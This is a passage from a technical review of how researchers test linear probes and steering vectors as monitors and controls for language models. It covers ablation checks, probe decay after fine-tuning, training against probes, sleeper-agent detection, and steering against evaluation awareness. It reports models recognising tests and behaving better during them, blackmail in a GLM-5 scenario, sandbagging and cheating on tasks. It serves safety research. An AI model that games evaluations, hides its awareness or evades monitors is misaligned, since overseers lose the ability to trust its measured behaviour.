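The best evidence that they do comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks: picking out the name that a sentence does not repeat, judging whether a price falls within a range, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions (the MMLU benchmark), and obeying an instruction to feign ignorance of Harry Potter. They fitted their predictors on ordinary prompts and tested them on two altered versions of each task, for ten shifted settings in all.

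Earlier research had at least partly worked out how models solve these tasks. In the name task, the model computes whether the correct name came first or second, and Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the subspace that holds this variable. Their strongest method, counterfactual simulation, copies the contents of that subspace from a new prompt into several prompts that the model is known to solve. If the model's answers to those prompts change to the names in the copied position, the variable has the expected effect, and the method predicts that the model will answer the new prompt correctly.

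Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor in eight of the ten settings and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. However, it is a different kind of tool from a concept direction because it intervenes on the model for every prediction. With K stored prompts, it takes K times as much compute as generating the answer once. The more relevant comparison is between ordinary probes trained at different places in the model. The table gives their AUROCs on the three tasks where the causal variable is not at the last token of the prompt.

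| Task and change | Probe on the causal variable | Probe on the last prompt token | Probe on features with no causal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency | 0.693 | 0.627 | 0.556 |
| Prices, with typos | 0.862 | 0.840 | 0.597 |
| Names, in Chinese | 0.806 | 0.607 | 0.541 |
| Names, question rephrased | 0.665 | 0.444 | 0.749 |
| Cities, template in another language | 0.910 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
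| Cities, different worked examples | 0.917 | 0.858 | 0.837 |

The averages are 0.81, 0.70 and 0.68. On MMLU and the Harry Potter task, the causal variable is at the last token, so the first two kinds of probe read from the same position and scored within 0.002 of each other. The exception is the rephrased name task, where the probe with no causal basis scored highest.

This supports the objection, but the experiment's design favoured that result. Huang and colleagues picked alterations that change only details irrelevant to the task and leave the method of solving it intact. Such alterations are likely to stop an incidentally correlated feature from predicting, but not a causal one. The experiment shows that causal features keep predicting when the shift leaves the mechanism unchanged. It doesn't cover shifts that change the mechanism, such as a model update, or a lie that the model produces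 by another route.

They also predicted correctness, not deception. Their method starts from a description of the algorithm that solves the task, and researchers have not agreed on such a description for deception. On MMLU, where the known mechanism covers little more than the multiple-choice format, causal methods predicted correctness on ordinary prompts no better than the model's own confidence did.

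Even on these tasks, Huang and colleagues found representations in early layers that had large effects on the answer but were poor predictors of whether it would be right, probably because the model computes them either way. The same would be true of lying. A model has to represent France to lie about its capital, so ablating that representation would disrupt the lie. But the representation would be useless for detecting lies, because the model also needs it to tell the truth.

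Medical statisticians have had a similar argument. According to *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024), choosing predictors for their causal relation to an outcome makes a model less likely to depend on variables that differ between settings. But *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) cites a finding by Hardt and Kim that using only causal variables reduces accuracy. This is unsurprising because doctors diagnose diseases largely from symptoms, which are effects of the disease.

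### The case for an ablation test

*A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, takes the objection much further. Its author distinguishes three uses of a direction: detecting a behaviour, steering against it, and silencing it by ablation. The author holds that only silencing shows that the model uses what the probe reads. On this view, a monitor that has passed only the usual checks may be reading a confound without anyone noticing, because its AUROC stays high and steering still works.

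The author fitted directions for refusal and sycophancy using both mean difference and logistic regression, then ablated each direction and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. The post reports four model families, but its main table lists only three.

| Model and behaviour | Mean difference ablated | Logistic-regression direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | behaviour drops | behaviour drops |
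| Gemma-2, refusal | behaviour rises by 3 points | behaviour drops |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | behaviour drops | no effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | no drop | no drop at three of four checkpoints |

On sycophancy, the direction from one fitting method passes the ablation test and the direction from the other fails, with the same model and layer. On refusal in Gemma-2, the method that failed passes and the one that passed fails. An ablation result therefore applies only to the fitted vector that was tested, and a team can't conclude from one failure that no direction at that layer would work.

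The post's text also says that every direction detects its behaviour with a held-out AUROC of at least 0.91, but its table gives 0.49 for the mean difference on Mistral-7B. That direction couldn't detect refusal, so its failure to suppress refusal isn't evidence that good detectors can lack causal influence.

The author attributes the failures of the mean difference to variation within each class, such as formality or length, that happens to go with the label. The proposed check works as follows:

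1. Compute the ordinary mean difference.
2. Remove the axis along which activations vary most within each class, then compute the mean difference again.
3. Take the cosine between the two. If it is at least 0.80, keep the ordinary version; otherwise use the adjusted one.
4. Ablate the chosen direction and compute a 95% confidence interval for the change in the behaviour. If the interval doesn't exclude zero in the expected direction, raise an alarm.

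On Gemma-2, the cosine was 0.54, and refusals rose 3 points with the original direction but fell 17 points with the adjusted one. The procedure found a working direction in 17 of 22 cases and flagged the other five.

Those figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the author chose the threshold of 0.80 on the same 22 cases. No case fell between 0.55 and 0.92, so any threshold in that gap would have given the same results. The author has the least confidence in this part of the proposal. The tests cover two behaviours and only linear directions. Later layers may also rebuild what ablation removes. The cosine compares two versions of the mean difference, so it can't assess a logistic-regression probe. For sycophancy in Llama-3, the cosine was 1.00, the highest possible value, but ablating the logistic-regression direction at the same layer had no effect.

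### Why a detector need not be a cause

The sycophancy result can equally be used to argue against the post. The logistic-regression direction detected sycophancy, but ablating it changed nothing. A team that wants to suppress sycophancy should discard the direction, though it remains just as useful for detecting when a model is being sycophantic. This outcome is unsurprising because detectors lean towards whatever varies least.

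Ablation tests what a direction does to the rest of the model, but a monitor depends on what makes the direction active. We have good causal grounds to trust a thermometer because heat expands the liquid, even though a thermometer fails every ablation test. The equivalent for a deception monitor is evidence that its score changes when the model switches between lying and telling the truth while everything else stays the same. Researchers get this evidence by intervening on the text, for example by placing a true and a false answer after the same prompt, or by finding a sentence that is sometimes a lie and sometimes true. These experiments rule out specific confounds, which ablation can't do.

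Probes can also transfer well without any causal test. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, researchers built detectors for models they had trained to behave badly when a hidden trigger appeared. They fitted the detectors on generic pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. These pairs contained no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour, yet the detectors' AUROCs exceeded 99%. The researchers had installed the hidden behaviour themselves, so neither this result nor an ablation test would show whether the detectors could catch behaviour that arose by accident, which might leave a fainter trace.

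A direction can pass an ablation test even when most of the features closest to it are not the ones that most affect the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started from a probe's truth direction that influences the model's behaviour. They used a sparse autoencoder to split it into features while Gemma-2-9B-Instruct judged statements under an instruction to answer deceptively. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

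Removing the features that the two rankings shared changed between 13% and 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Yet the probe-only features moved the probe's score about five times as much as the shared ones did. A direction as a whole can therefore affect behaviour even when much of its score comes from features that have little effect on the answer.

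Amplifying a feature can reduce the behaviour that a monitor would use the feature to detect. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's testing, gives an example. Researchers amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in a transcript where the model had been searching for credentials it was not supposed to have. The model searched less, often because it stopped and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more likely, while strong amplification made the model refuse. A monitor that flags high values of such a feature might therefore mostly catch refusals.

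*Probing is not enough*, a forum post, proposes an audit for probes. Its author had trained a probe for whether a model believes that it is being monitored, and the probe turned out to be tracking the text of the prompt. The audit asks for causal tests, but a probe without them gets the verdict "insufficient evidence", which means it may still be useful. This is a sensible middle position, but it seems too strict for a monitor on a fixed model that faces inputs like those in its tests, because the held-out results already show how well the monitor works on such inputs.

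### When the standard should rise

#### After further training

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four targets, including harmful requests and personal data, on two models, then kept the probes fixed while applying twelve kinds of update to the models. After quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases. After fine-tuning, it fell that far in 43% to 54% of cases, and about one probe in seven dropped below 0.70. Across all the updates, probes for personal data were the most fragile (57% had a large drop), and probes for whether a request calls for refusal were the most stable (8%).

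However, the updated models usually still contained the information. New probes trained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of each model and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In a follow-up test, this map repaired all 111 cases that needed it, without new labels or ablation. A model update alone is therefore not a reason to require causal evidence.

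Model updates harm probes to very different degrees. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC on later versions of four model families, even though training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35°. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes on models still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. A probe's false positive rate doesn't always change with its accuracy. An earlier study had found that probes lost accuracy at most layers between Qwen2.5-7B and its chat version. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined the same update and found that, with the threshold unchanged, the false positive rate stayed within a factor of two.

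Causal evidence also goes out of date. The necessity-check post quotes a passage from the Mythos Preview system card in which Anthropic reports that post-training often changed how individual features affected the model's behaviour. The passage concerns an attempt to explain how training changed misbehaviour, though the post presents it as a concern about monitoring with probes. Anthropic's researchers cut off transcripts of misbehaviour just before the bad action and had both the original pretrained model and the final one continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions became more common with training, while deception and destructive actions became somewhat rarer. The researchers wanted to explain these changes by features becoming more or less active, but could not, partly because the same feature no longer had the same effect.

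If training changes what a feature does, an ablation result from before the update is not evidence that the monitor still works afterwards. A team that relies on causal evidence therefore has to repeat both the intervention and the held-out test after the update.

#### When the score becomes a training signal

A team that trains a model to lower a probe's score is using the probe for control as well as monitoring. It assumes that lowering the score will improve the model's behaviour, and that assumption needs evidence from an intervention.

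*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested the assumption with probes for harmful content and for dishonesty. When the harmfulness probes stayed fixed during training, the probe penalty fell to zero, which would have looked like complete success to anyone watching only the probes, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmfulness fell substantially when the researchers kept updating the probes as the model changed. Training against dishonesty probes updated in the same way raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score on the MASK benchmark from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

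New linear probes, fitted after training with continuously updated probes, still reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. These results count against the absolute rule, held by some people in AI safety, that nobody should ever train against interpretability tools because it may teach models to evade them. However, the researchers tested the new probes on examples from the same source as the probes' training data, and they leave open what stronger optimisation would do.

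The improved behaviour also fell somewhat short of what a safety team would want. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the selected models' replies, and many other replies were broken text. A probe's score doesn't specify what a good answer looks like, so a team that trains on it should measure the behaviour separately and keep a detector that wasn't used in training.

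#### When the model may respond to the monitor

Researchers can train models so that probes miss a behaviour that is still present. A monitor might also unintentionally change how a model behaves, if training rewards whatever avoids an alarm. The past correlation between the monitor's score and the behaviour is then a poor guide, because the process that produces the behaviour now depends on the score.

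The demand for necessity is most persuasive here. If a model could not deceive without the direction, it could escape the monitor only by giving up deception. It might keep deceiving and still escape a monitor that reads an incidental correlate. The probe-only features in the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the connection between a score and a behaviour can be loose.

But an ablation can't establish necessity in the sense this argument needs. It shows only what the present network relies on, which Jiang calls fragility, and retraining could change that. An ablation that leaves the behaviour intact is still useful because it shows that another route already exists. If the ablation eliminates the behaviour, the next step should be to test whether people who know about the monitor can get the behaviour past it. Anthropic recommended a similar test in a 2025 post on harmful-content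 classifiers that need little compute, some of them linear probes. The classifiers did well on held-out data, including prompts written by outside attackers, but those attackers had been working against other classifiers. Anthropic therefore recommended testing the new classifiers against attackers who adapt to them before relying on the figures.

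## Testing a direction for behaviour control

To change what a model does, an operator has to add a direction to the model's activations, not just read it. The operator therefore needs to test whether adding the direction changes the generated text as intended, on inputs not used to fit or tune it, with side effects the operator can accept. A direction fails this test if it makes the model more candid but garbles every fifth reply, or if it works only on the questions used to choose its strength.

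Passing the sufficiency test does not show that the model normally uses the direction. In an OR gate where either A or B produces C, switching A on always produces C, even if B accounts for every case of C in ordinary use. Steering can also act through a pathway that ordinary inputs never reach. These limits matter for explaining or removing the behaviour, but not if the goal is only to increase it. Some directions pass both the sufficiency test and the necessity test. The refusal direction in chat models is the best-known example, but it isn't safe to assume that other directions also pass both.

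### Choosing and sweeping the strength

A steering strength of 3 means little by itself, because activations differ in size between layers and models. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Nimun Bajwa and Massimo Poesio instead measured strength relative to the gap between the average example without a behaviour and the average example with it. A coefficient of 1 moves the first average to the second. They fitted directions for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes awareness (whether a situation could have serious consequences) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and steered five neighbouring layers at once with seven coefficients from −2 to 2.

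The shape of the dose-response curve from a sweep like this is more informative than its highest point. If a direction controls a behaviour, the behaviour should increase steadily over some range of strengths. An effect that appears only at the top of the range, where the text also becomes incoherent, probably comes from damage to the model. Damage is also likely when adding and subtracting the direction have the same effect. For example, on role-played deception, the mean-difference direction raised one measure of deception by 0.35 at a coefficient of 2 and by 0.12 at −2.

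The class gap is a poor unit for comparing several directions, though it is convenient for a single one. Only the mean difference, Δμ, can move one class average onto the other. For any other unit direction w, the calibration can match only the two averages' scores along w. The push then has length w·Δμ, which is the length of Δμ times the cosine between w and Δμ. At the same coefficient, a probe direction with a cosine of 0.3 therefore gives a push only 30% as long as the mean difference does. This may be one reason logistic regression steered so weakly here. On arithmetic questions, text steered with it kept a coherence of about 8 out of 10 at every strength, while the mean difference reduced coherence to 1 at both ends of the sweep.

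### Random directions that do equal damage

A steering result needs a comparison with directions that have nothing to do with the concept, at strengths that do equal damage. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, matched side effects on neutral prompts, as Sadeghi and Becker did, at a Kullback–Leibler divergence κ of about 0.1. For small pushes, the change in a behaviour score s is then

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

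Here ∇s is the gradient of the score, the change in activation that raises it fastest, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small push changes the model's next-token probabilities. With κ fixed, a direction does well only if it changes the behaviour a lot relative to everything else it changes.

Luo and colleagues applied this test to a mean-difference vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They scored how strongly the model preferred one of two fixed answers, and the vector raised this score by an average of 4.23 over 128 items. They compared this increase with the effects of 320 control directions of each of three kinds.

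| Control directions | How they are built | 95th percentile of their effects | Number that beat the vector | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | At random in the whole space | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Subspace | At random within the eight directions along which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | From the same example pairs, after flipping each pair's difference at random | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

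Isotropic directions are the usual control, but they provide a weak test. In a space with thousands of dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to the tested vector, so beating them shows little more than that the vector isn't an arbitrary push. Sign-randomised directions are much harder to beat, but partly because many of them still point in much the same direction as the tested vector. All four that beat it had cosines above 0.8 with it. Luo and colleagues record a failure because the vector missed the 1% significance level they had fixed in advance (p = 0.016). They also recommend publishing the cosines between the controls and the tested vector, which takes one line of linear algebra and no further runs of the model.

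The number of random control directions also limits how small the p-value can be. With B directions, the minimum is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.077 for 12 directions. Luo and colleagues began with 100 directions of each kind and found that, after correcting for three comparisons, even a perfect result would have given a p-value of 0.03.

An average can also hide inputs on which the intervention backfires. The seventh smallest of the 128 effects Luo and colleagues measured was −1.5, so on seven items the vector moved the model at least that far in the wrong direction. In a product, users in these cases would get more flattery from an intervention meant to reduce it. The vector failed this part of the test against all three kinds of control, although nobody has established how large an improvement must be for the test to detect it.

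### Scoring what the model writes

Many steering experiments measure only the probability of a single word, because doing so takes little compute. Bajwa and Poesio measured this and also tested steering on text the model wrote freely. In the first test, the model saw a transcript and a question about it, such as whether the assistant had been deceptive. They steered the transcript's tokens and measured how far the answer moved from no towards yes. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that a transcript without the behaviour got the answer normally given to one with it. In the second test, they steered the model while it wrote its own reply, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the reply from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and separately for coherence.

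The table gives the results on data unlike the training data.

| Test data | Best direction by the readout, at a coefficient of 2 | Graded behaviour in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, scenarios with identical answers | Mean difference, 0.05 | Within 1.4 points of an unsteered 2.1 |
| Deception, role-play | Mean difference, 0.35 | Within 1.3 points of an unsteered 6.7 |
| High stakes, real conversations | Mean difference, 1.34 | At most 2.4, from an unsteered 1.7 |
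| Sycophancy, arithmetic | Attention probe, 0.77 | Flat near 1, except for the mean difference at a coefficient of 1, which reached 9.4 |

Measured by the readout, the mean difference steered best for deception and high stakes, in line with most earlier work. For sycophancy, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to steered better. Sycophantic and candid replies differed mainly in their last word, and averaging over a whole reply dilutes that word, which may explain the result. Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with the mean difference taken at the last token, although it was their best sycophancy detector.

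The model's free text barely changed outside the training data. With a shift of 1.34 on high stakes, the model judged harmless conversations to be more serious than the serious ones, but its own replies hardly changed. On sycophancy, the mean difference at a coefficient of 1 made the model agree with false sums nearly every time, while the readout moved by 0.92 in the opposite direction. A team using only the readout would have discarded this setting, the only one that worked. Coherence had also dropped to 4.2, which the behaviour grade alone would not have shown.

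These grades come from 24 replies per setting and a judge that nobody compared with human raters. Luo and colleagues compared their own automatic judge with human raters, and the judge failed, with an F1 score of 0.56 (perfect agreement would be 1). Their human raters found that steering helped a DeepSeek model correct factual errors but did not help Qwen. The preference between fixed answers had carried over to new data only in Qwen, so a team relying on that easier measure would have picked the wrong model.

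### When a null result means something

If steering has no effect, the model may not use the direction, but the steering may also have been too weak or applied in the wrong place, the prompts may have left no room for change, or the scoring may have been too coarse to detect it. A positive control helps distinguish these explanations by running the same procedure on a vector that should work. Luo and colleagues used one that makes a model continue English text in French. It passed their whole test in both model families, so the sycophancy vector's failure can't be explained by a test that no vector could pass.

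In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tried to steer a model's betting with a concept direction, with little effect. They were looking for the realisation effect, in which people tend to chase a loss while it exists only on paper and become cautious once they have settled it. In Gemma 3 4B, a mean-difference direction separated paper from settled outcomes on new prompts. Adding it at five strengths between −50 and 150 left the median wager unchanged at all five. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs on a scale up to 1,000, including a rise of 12 francs at −50, where it should have moved the other way.

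As a check, they asked the model to classify each scenario as paper or settled. It answered "settled" 14% of the time without steering, 20% at a strength of 100 and 12% at −100. The unchanged wagers show that this vector, added at one layer and the final token, is useless for control. They don't show that the model ignores the concept when it takes risks, because the intervention also hardly changed its answer to a question about the concept itself. It was also unclear what successful steering would look like, because the model's wagers did not follow the human pattern before any steering. In addition, 222 of the 648 replies at a strength of −50 didn't consist of the two numbers the task asked for.

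Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, interpreted flat curves only after the scoring had passed a control. The study built two empathy directions in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, one for sharing a person's feelings and one for showing an understanding of them. The control tested whether each scoring tool could distinguish replies to emotional prompts from replies to neutral ones, and for shared feeling all of them could. Adding the shared-feeling direction gave partial control at best, raising the score by 26% of the natural gap between the two sorts of reply in Qwen2.5-7B, 8% in Llama-3.1-8B and 4% in Gemma-2-9b.

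The curves for understanding were flat in all three models, even though steering had visibly changed the text. Jisun then gave the scoring classifier 16 pairs of equally warm replies that differed only in how much understanding they showed. The classifier could not reliably tell them apart, so the study reports the effect as unmeasurable rather than absent. The six volunteers on the human panel picked the intended reply in only 23 of 42 comparisons designed to have an obvious answer, so it is unclear whether any reader would notice the gain in shared feeling.

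The most extreme null result is the hardest to interpret. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models, from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, along a direction for false answers to trivia questions. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength. They acknowledge that the direction may only correlate with false answers rather than cause them, or that they steered badly, since they intervened at one layer and only at the position before the first word of the answer. Requiring a correct answer is also a strict test, because steering cannot supply a fact that a model never learned. Still, even poor steering should turn a few wrong answers into right ones by chance. Qwen2.5-7B had about 180 wrong answers, and none became right at any of the six strengths, so the first thing to check is whether the vector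 changed the text at all.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

A direction that represents a concept well sometimes fails to control it, or controls it on one prompt but not another. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain this by splitting the effect of steering into three factors. They measure a concept by the total probability of a list of tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let r be a vector with a 1 for each token on the list and a 0 for every other token, and let p be the model's next-token probabilities. The Jacobian J is the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the logits, the scores from which the model computes p.

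Adding v changes the logits by Jv. A token's probability then grows in proportion to its current probability and to how far its logit rises above the average. Summed over the list, this gives a covariance, which factors in the usual way:

change in the concept ≈ Cov(r, Jv) = σ(Jv) · σ(r) · Corr(r, Jv)

Here σ is a standard deviation, and each quantity weights the tokens by p.

- **Capacity**, σ(Jv), is how much a push along v changes the output in any way.
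- **Responsiveness**, σ(r), is how easily the concept's share of the output can change. If the listed tokens have total probability P, it equals √(P(1 − P)), which is near zero when they are very unlikely or almost certain.
- **Alignment**, Corr(r, Jv), is how far the push favours the listed tokens over others.

If a vector raises the logits of the listed tokens by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, the formula gives P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.001 when P is 0.001. The same vector is therefore about 250 times as effective when P is 0.5. This is a problem for a sufficiency test, which needs prompts that don't already produce the behaviour, because responsiveness is often low on those prompts.

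Shafran and Geva measured the three factors for 50 concepts in four models, on 16,000 passages of web text. They compared passages in the top quarter for each factor with those in the bottom quarter. Low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that adding the concept's direction made the concept less likely.

A vector's capacity and alignment also depend on the text. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a push along the direction for green has the most capacity at the final word. But its alignment there is 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green", and steering at "green" affects the answer 3.2 times as much as steering at the final word. The best direction for promoting a concept in one context kept at most 40% of its alignment in another. A steering vector averaged over many examples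 is therefore a compromise between contexts, and can easily work poorly on new inputs.

The same analysis suggests a way to train probes that are better for steering. At each layer, most of a model's sensitivity lay in a few dozen directions out of thousands. Shafran and Geva averaged this sensitivity over many contexts, kept the 128 most sensitive directions, and trained probes using only those. The median steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, rose by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

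These gains are over ordinary probes, and the plain mean difference often steered about as well. The advantage of a causal probe is therefore that the same direction can both detect a concept and steer behaviour tolerably well. The method also needs a list of tokens that express the concept. That works for refusal, but a lie usually contains no words that give it away, so it isn't obvious how to build a causal probe for deception.

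### Many vectors, one behaviour

Success at steering doesn't single out one vector either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short proof. If a vector v₀ has no effect on the logits, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and steering with v + v₀ gives the same output as steering with v. Any multiple of v₀ works equally well, so infinitely many vectors share the same effect. In the worked example where the later layers use only the first coordinate, (1, 0), (1, 5) and (1, −5) all steer identically.

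The proof covers small pushes, for which the model behaves almost linearly, and it assumes that some directions have no effect. Shafran and Geva's measurements make it plausible that many directions have almost no effect on any one prompt. But J changes from prompt to prompt, so a v₀ that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Two vectors that act alike throughout a test can therefore have different effects in use.

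Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the measured trait by about 0.12 standard deviations on average, which they count as negligible. They then compared the mean difference with the direction along which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

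This result could mean that two nearly opposite vectors have the same effect, or that both have very little effect. A claim of equivalence therefore needs a positive control as well as a null result. The proof is the stronger part of the argument. It shows that adding a vector can make a model more honest even if the vector isn't the model's representation of honesty.

### Testing suppression separately

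Most of these experiments add a behaviour to prompts that lack it, but safety teams more often want to remove one. The negative half of a coefficient sweep on such prompts doesn't test suppression. Every prompt that Bajwa and Poesio steered lacked the behaviour, so negative coefficients had nothing to suppress. At those coefficients, the curves were flat on one dataset, negative on another and rising on a third. They conclude that suppression needs its own evaluation, on prompts that produce the behaviour.

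The prompts used to test whether subtracting a direction suppresses a behaviour should produce that behaviour in different ways. Suppose a model flatters users when it represents them as experts, and also when it represents them as upset. Adding the expert direction produces flattery, so the direction passes a test of induction. Subtracting it stops the model flattering supposed experts but has no effect on how it flatters upset users. Subtracting it more strongly would help with upset users only if both representations contribute to the same sum that determines flattery.

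A strength sweep can help show which problem a team has. If the rate of flattery is still falling at the strongest setting that leaves the text coherent, the team may only need a better vector or more layers. If the rate levels off well above zero, an alternative route is more likely, and the team should look at what the remaining flattering responses have in common.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

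The most consequential use of suppression so far is in safety testing. Models often recognise a test and behave better during it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so auditors subtract a direction for evaluation awareness. This involves two claims: that the subtraction stops the model from recognising the test, and that the model then behaves as it would in ordinary use.

The first claim is hard to check because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility unprompted in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An auditor who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi expects the gap between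 recognising a test and mentioning it to widen in later models.

Researchers have therefore trained models to signal their awareness in other ways. Hua and colleagues trained one to add Python type hints (a kind of code annotation) whenever it judged that it was being evaluated, and found that steering towards deployment made the hints less common. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) extended the idea beyond code in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply when it recognises an evaluation, and to leave any mention of evaluation out of its written reasoning.

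Donnelly and colleagues then steered this model with one of Hua and colleagues' directions, a mean difference between prompts that describe an evaluation and prompts that describe deployment. Subtracting it at six layers lowered the rate of section signs from 98.2% to 76.0%. Adding it at a different set of six layers raised the rate from 4.4% to 23.6%. They had chosen the layers and strengths that worked best on these same kinds of prompts without harming performance, so the figures, if anything, overstate the effect of steering. A sentence in the system prompt telling the model that it was in an evaluation had a much larger effect, raising the rate from 5.0% to 94.3% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

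The induction result shows that the direction can produce the behaviour. The suppression result shows that about three quarters of the behaviour remains without the direction, and an auditor has to worry about that remainder. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. With the recognition rates above, an ordinary audit would measure about 0.2% misbehaviour, and an audit with steering would measure 2.4%. Steering improves the estimate, but it is still only a quarter of the rate that users would see.

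The main evidence for the second claim, about behaviour, comes from Anthropic's system cards. Subtracting evaluation-awareness vectors from Claude Opus 4.6 led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", according to a passage quoted in *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*. The increases were mostly in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. For Claude Mythos Preview, hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness* reports the same increases and little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. It also describes a chart of six steering conditions on which misalignment tended to be higher where evaluation awareness was higher. If that is right, less awareness alone can't explain the extra misbehaviour.

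#### What the control vectors showed

A vector could also make a model misbehave by disturbing it in some way unrelated to whether it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic used random vectors as controls to check for this. According to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, apparently from the Opus 4.6 card, the random vectors had substantially smaller effects than the strongest evaluation-awareness vector. The other evaluation-awareness vectors also had substantially smaller effects than the strongest one, which makes the result less reassuring.

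Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on GLM-5, an open-weight model, with a tougher control. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a machine-written news item by Smith, summarises the results, which the researchers published on the forum LessWrong. They built control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluation, such as one about placing a book on the top shelf and another about placing it on the bottom shelf. In a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail, the bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as an evaluation-awareness vector did. The model usually chose blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf it never did and made many remarks about being in a test.

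A vector built from sentences about high shelves can change GLM-5's behaviour in an evaluation scenario without showing that the model represents evaluations as high shelves. The difference between two sentences contains much besides their topic, and part of it may happen to lie along directions that matter for the scenario. Random vectors are too weak a control because a model is sensitive to few directions, and random vectors mostly miss them. A better test uses many unrelated sentence pairs as controls, matches them for side effects, and reports their cosines with the vector under test. The institute's researchers still think that Anthropic's experiments probably revealed real test-gaming, but they advise caution about safety claims that rest on steering.

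A reader's replication of the forum post *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* shows both problems on a small scale. The original vector raised a model's power-seeking score from 19 to 33, while a random vector at the same strength raised it to 24, so more than a third of the change might be unrelated to grading. The reader then split the vector in two. The part labelled "evaluator-only" raised the score to 42 and the part labelled "criterion-only" lowered it to 13, so the original result combined two opposite effects.

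#### Which awareness to suppress

Evaluation awareness may also be a blend of two kinds of thought. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes a model that reasons "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from one that reasons "the user is testing my boundaries". On a set of risky requests, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning took the first form, under every steering condition tested. A vector that suppresses both kinds of thought could therefore raise or lower compliance depending on which was more common, even if it suppressed evaluation awareness exactly as intended. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), suppressing test awareness made some models safer and others more willing to carry out harmful tasks.

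A direction can detect tests well without being useful for suppression. The mean-difference direction in *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* separated evaluation from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.99 on familiar wording and about 0.81 on new wording, compared with about 0.64 for controls such as random directions and prompt length. The same study's causal tests of the direction against sandbagging gave negative results. An auditor can therefore use the direction to flag prompts that the model may take for a test, but shouldn't treat a clean result under steering as evidence that the model isn't hiding anything.

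## Testing a direction for removing knowledge or capability

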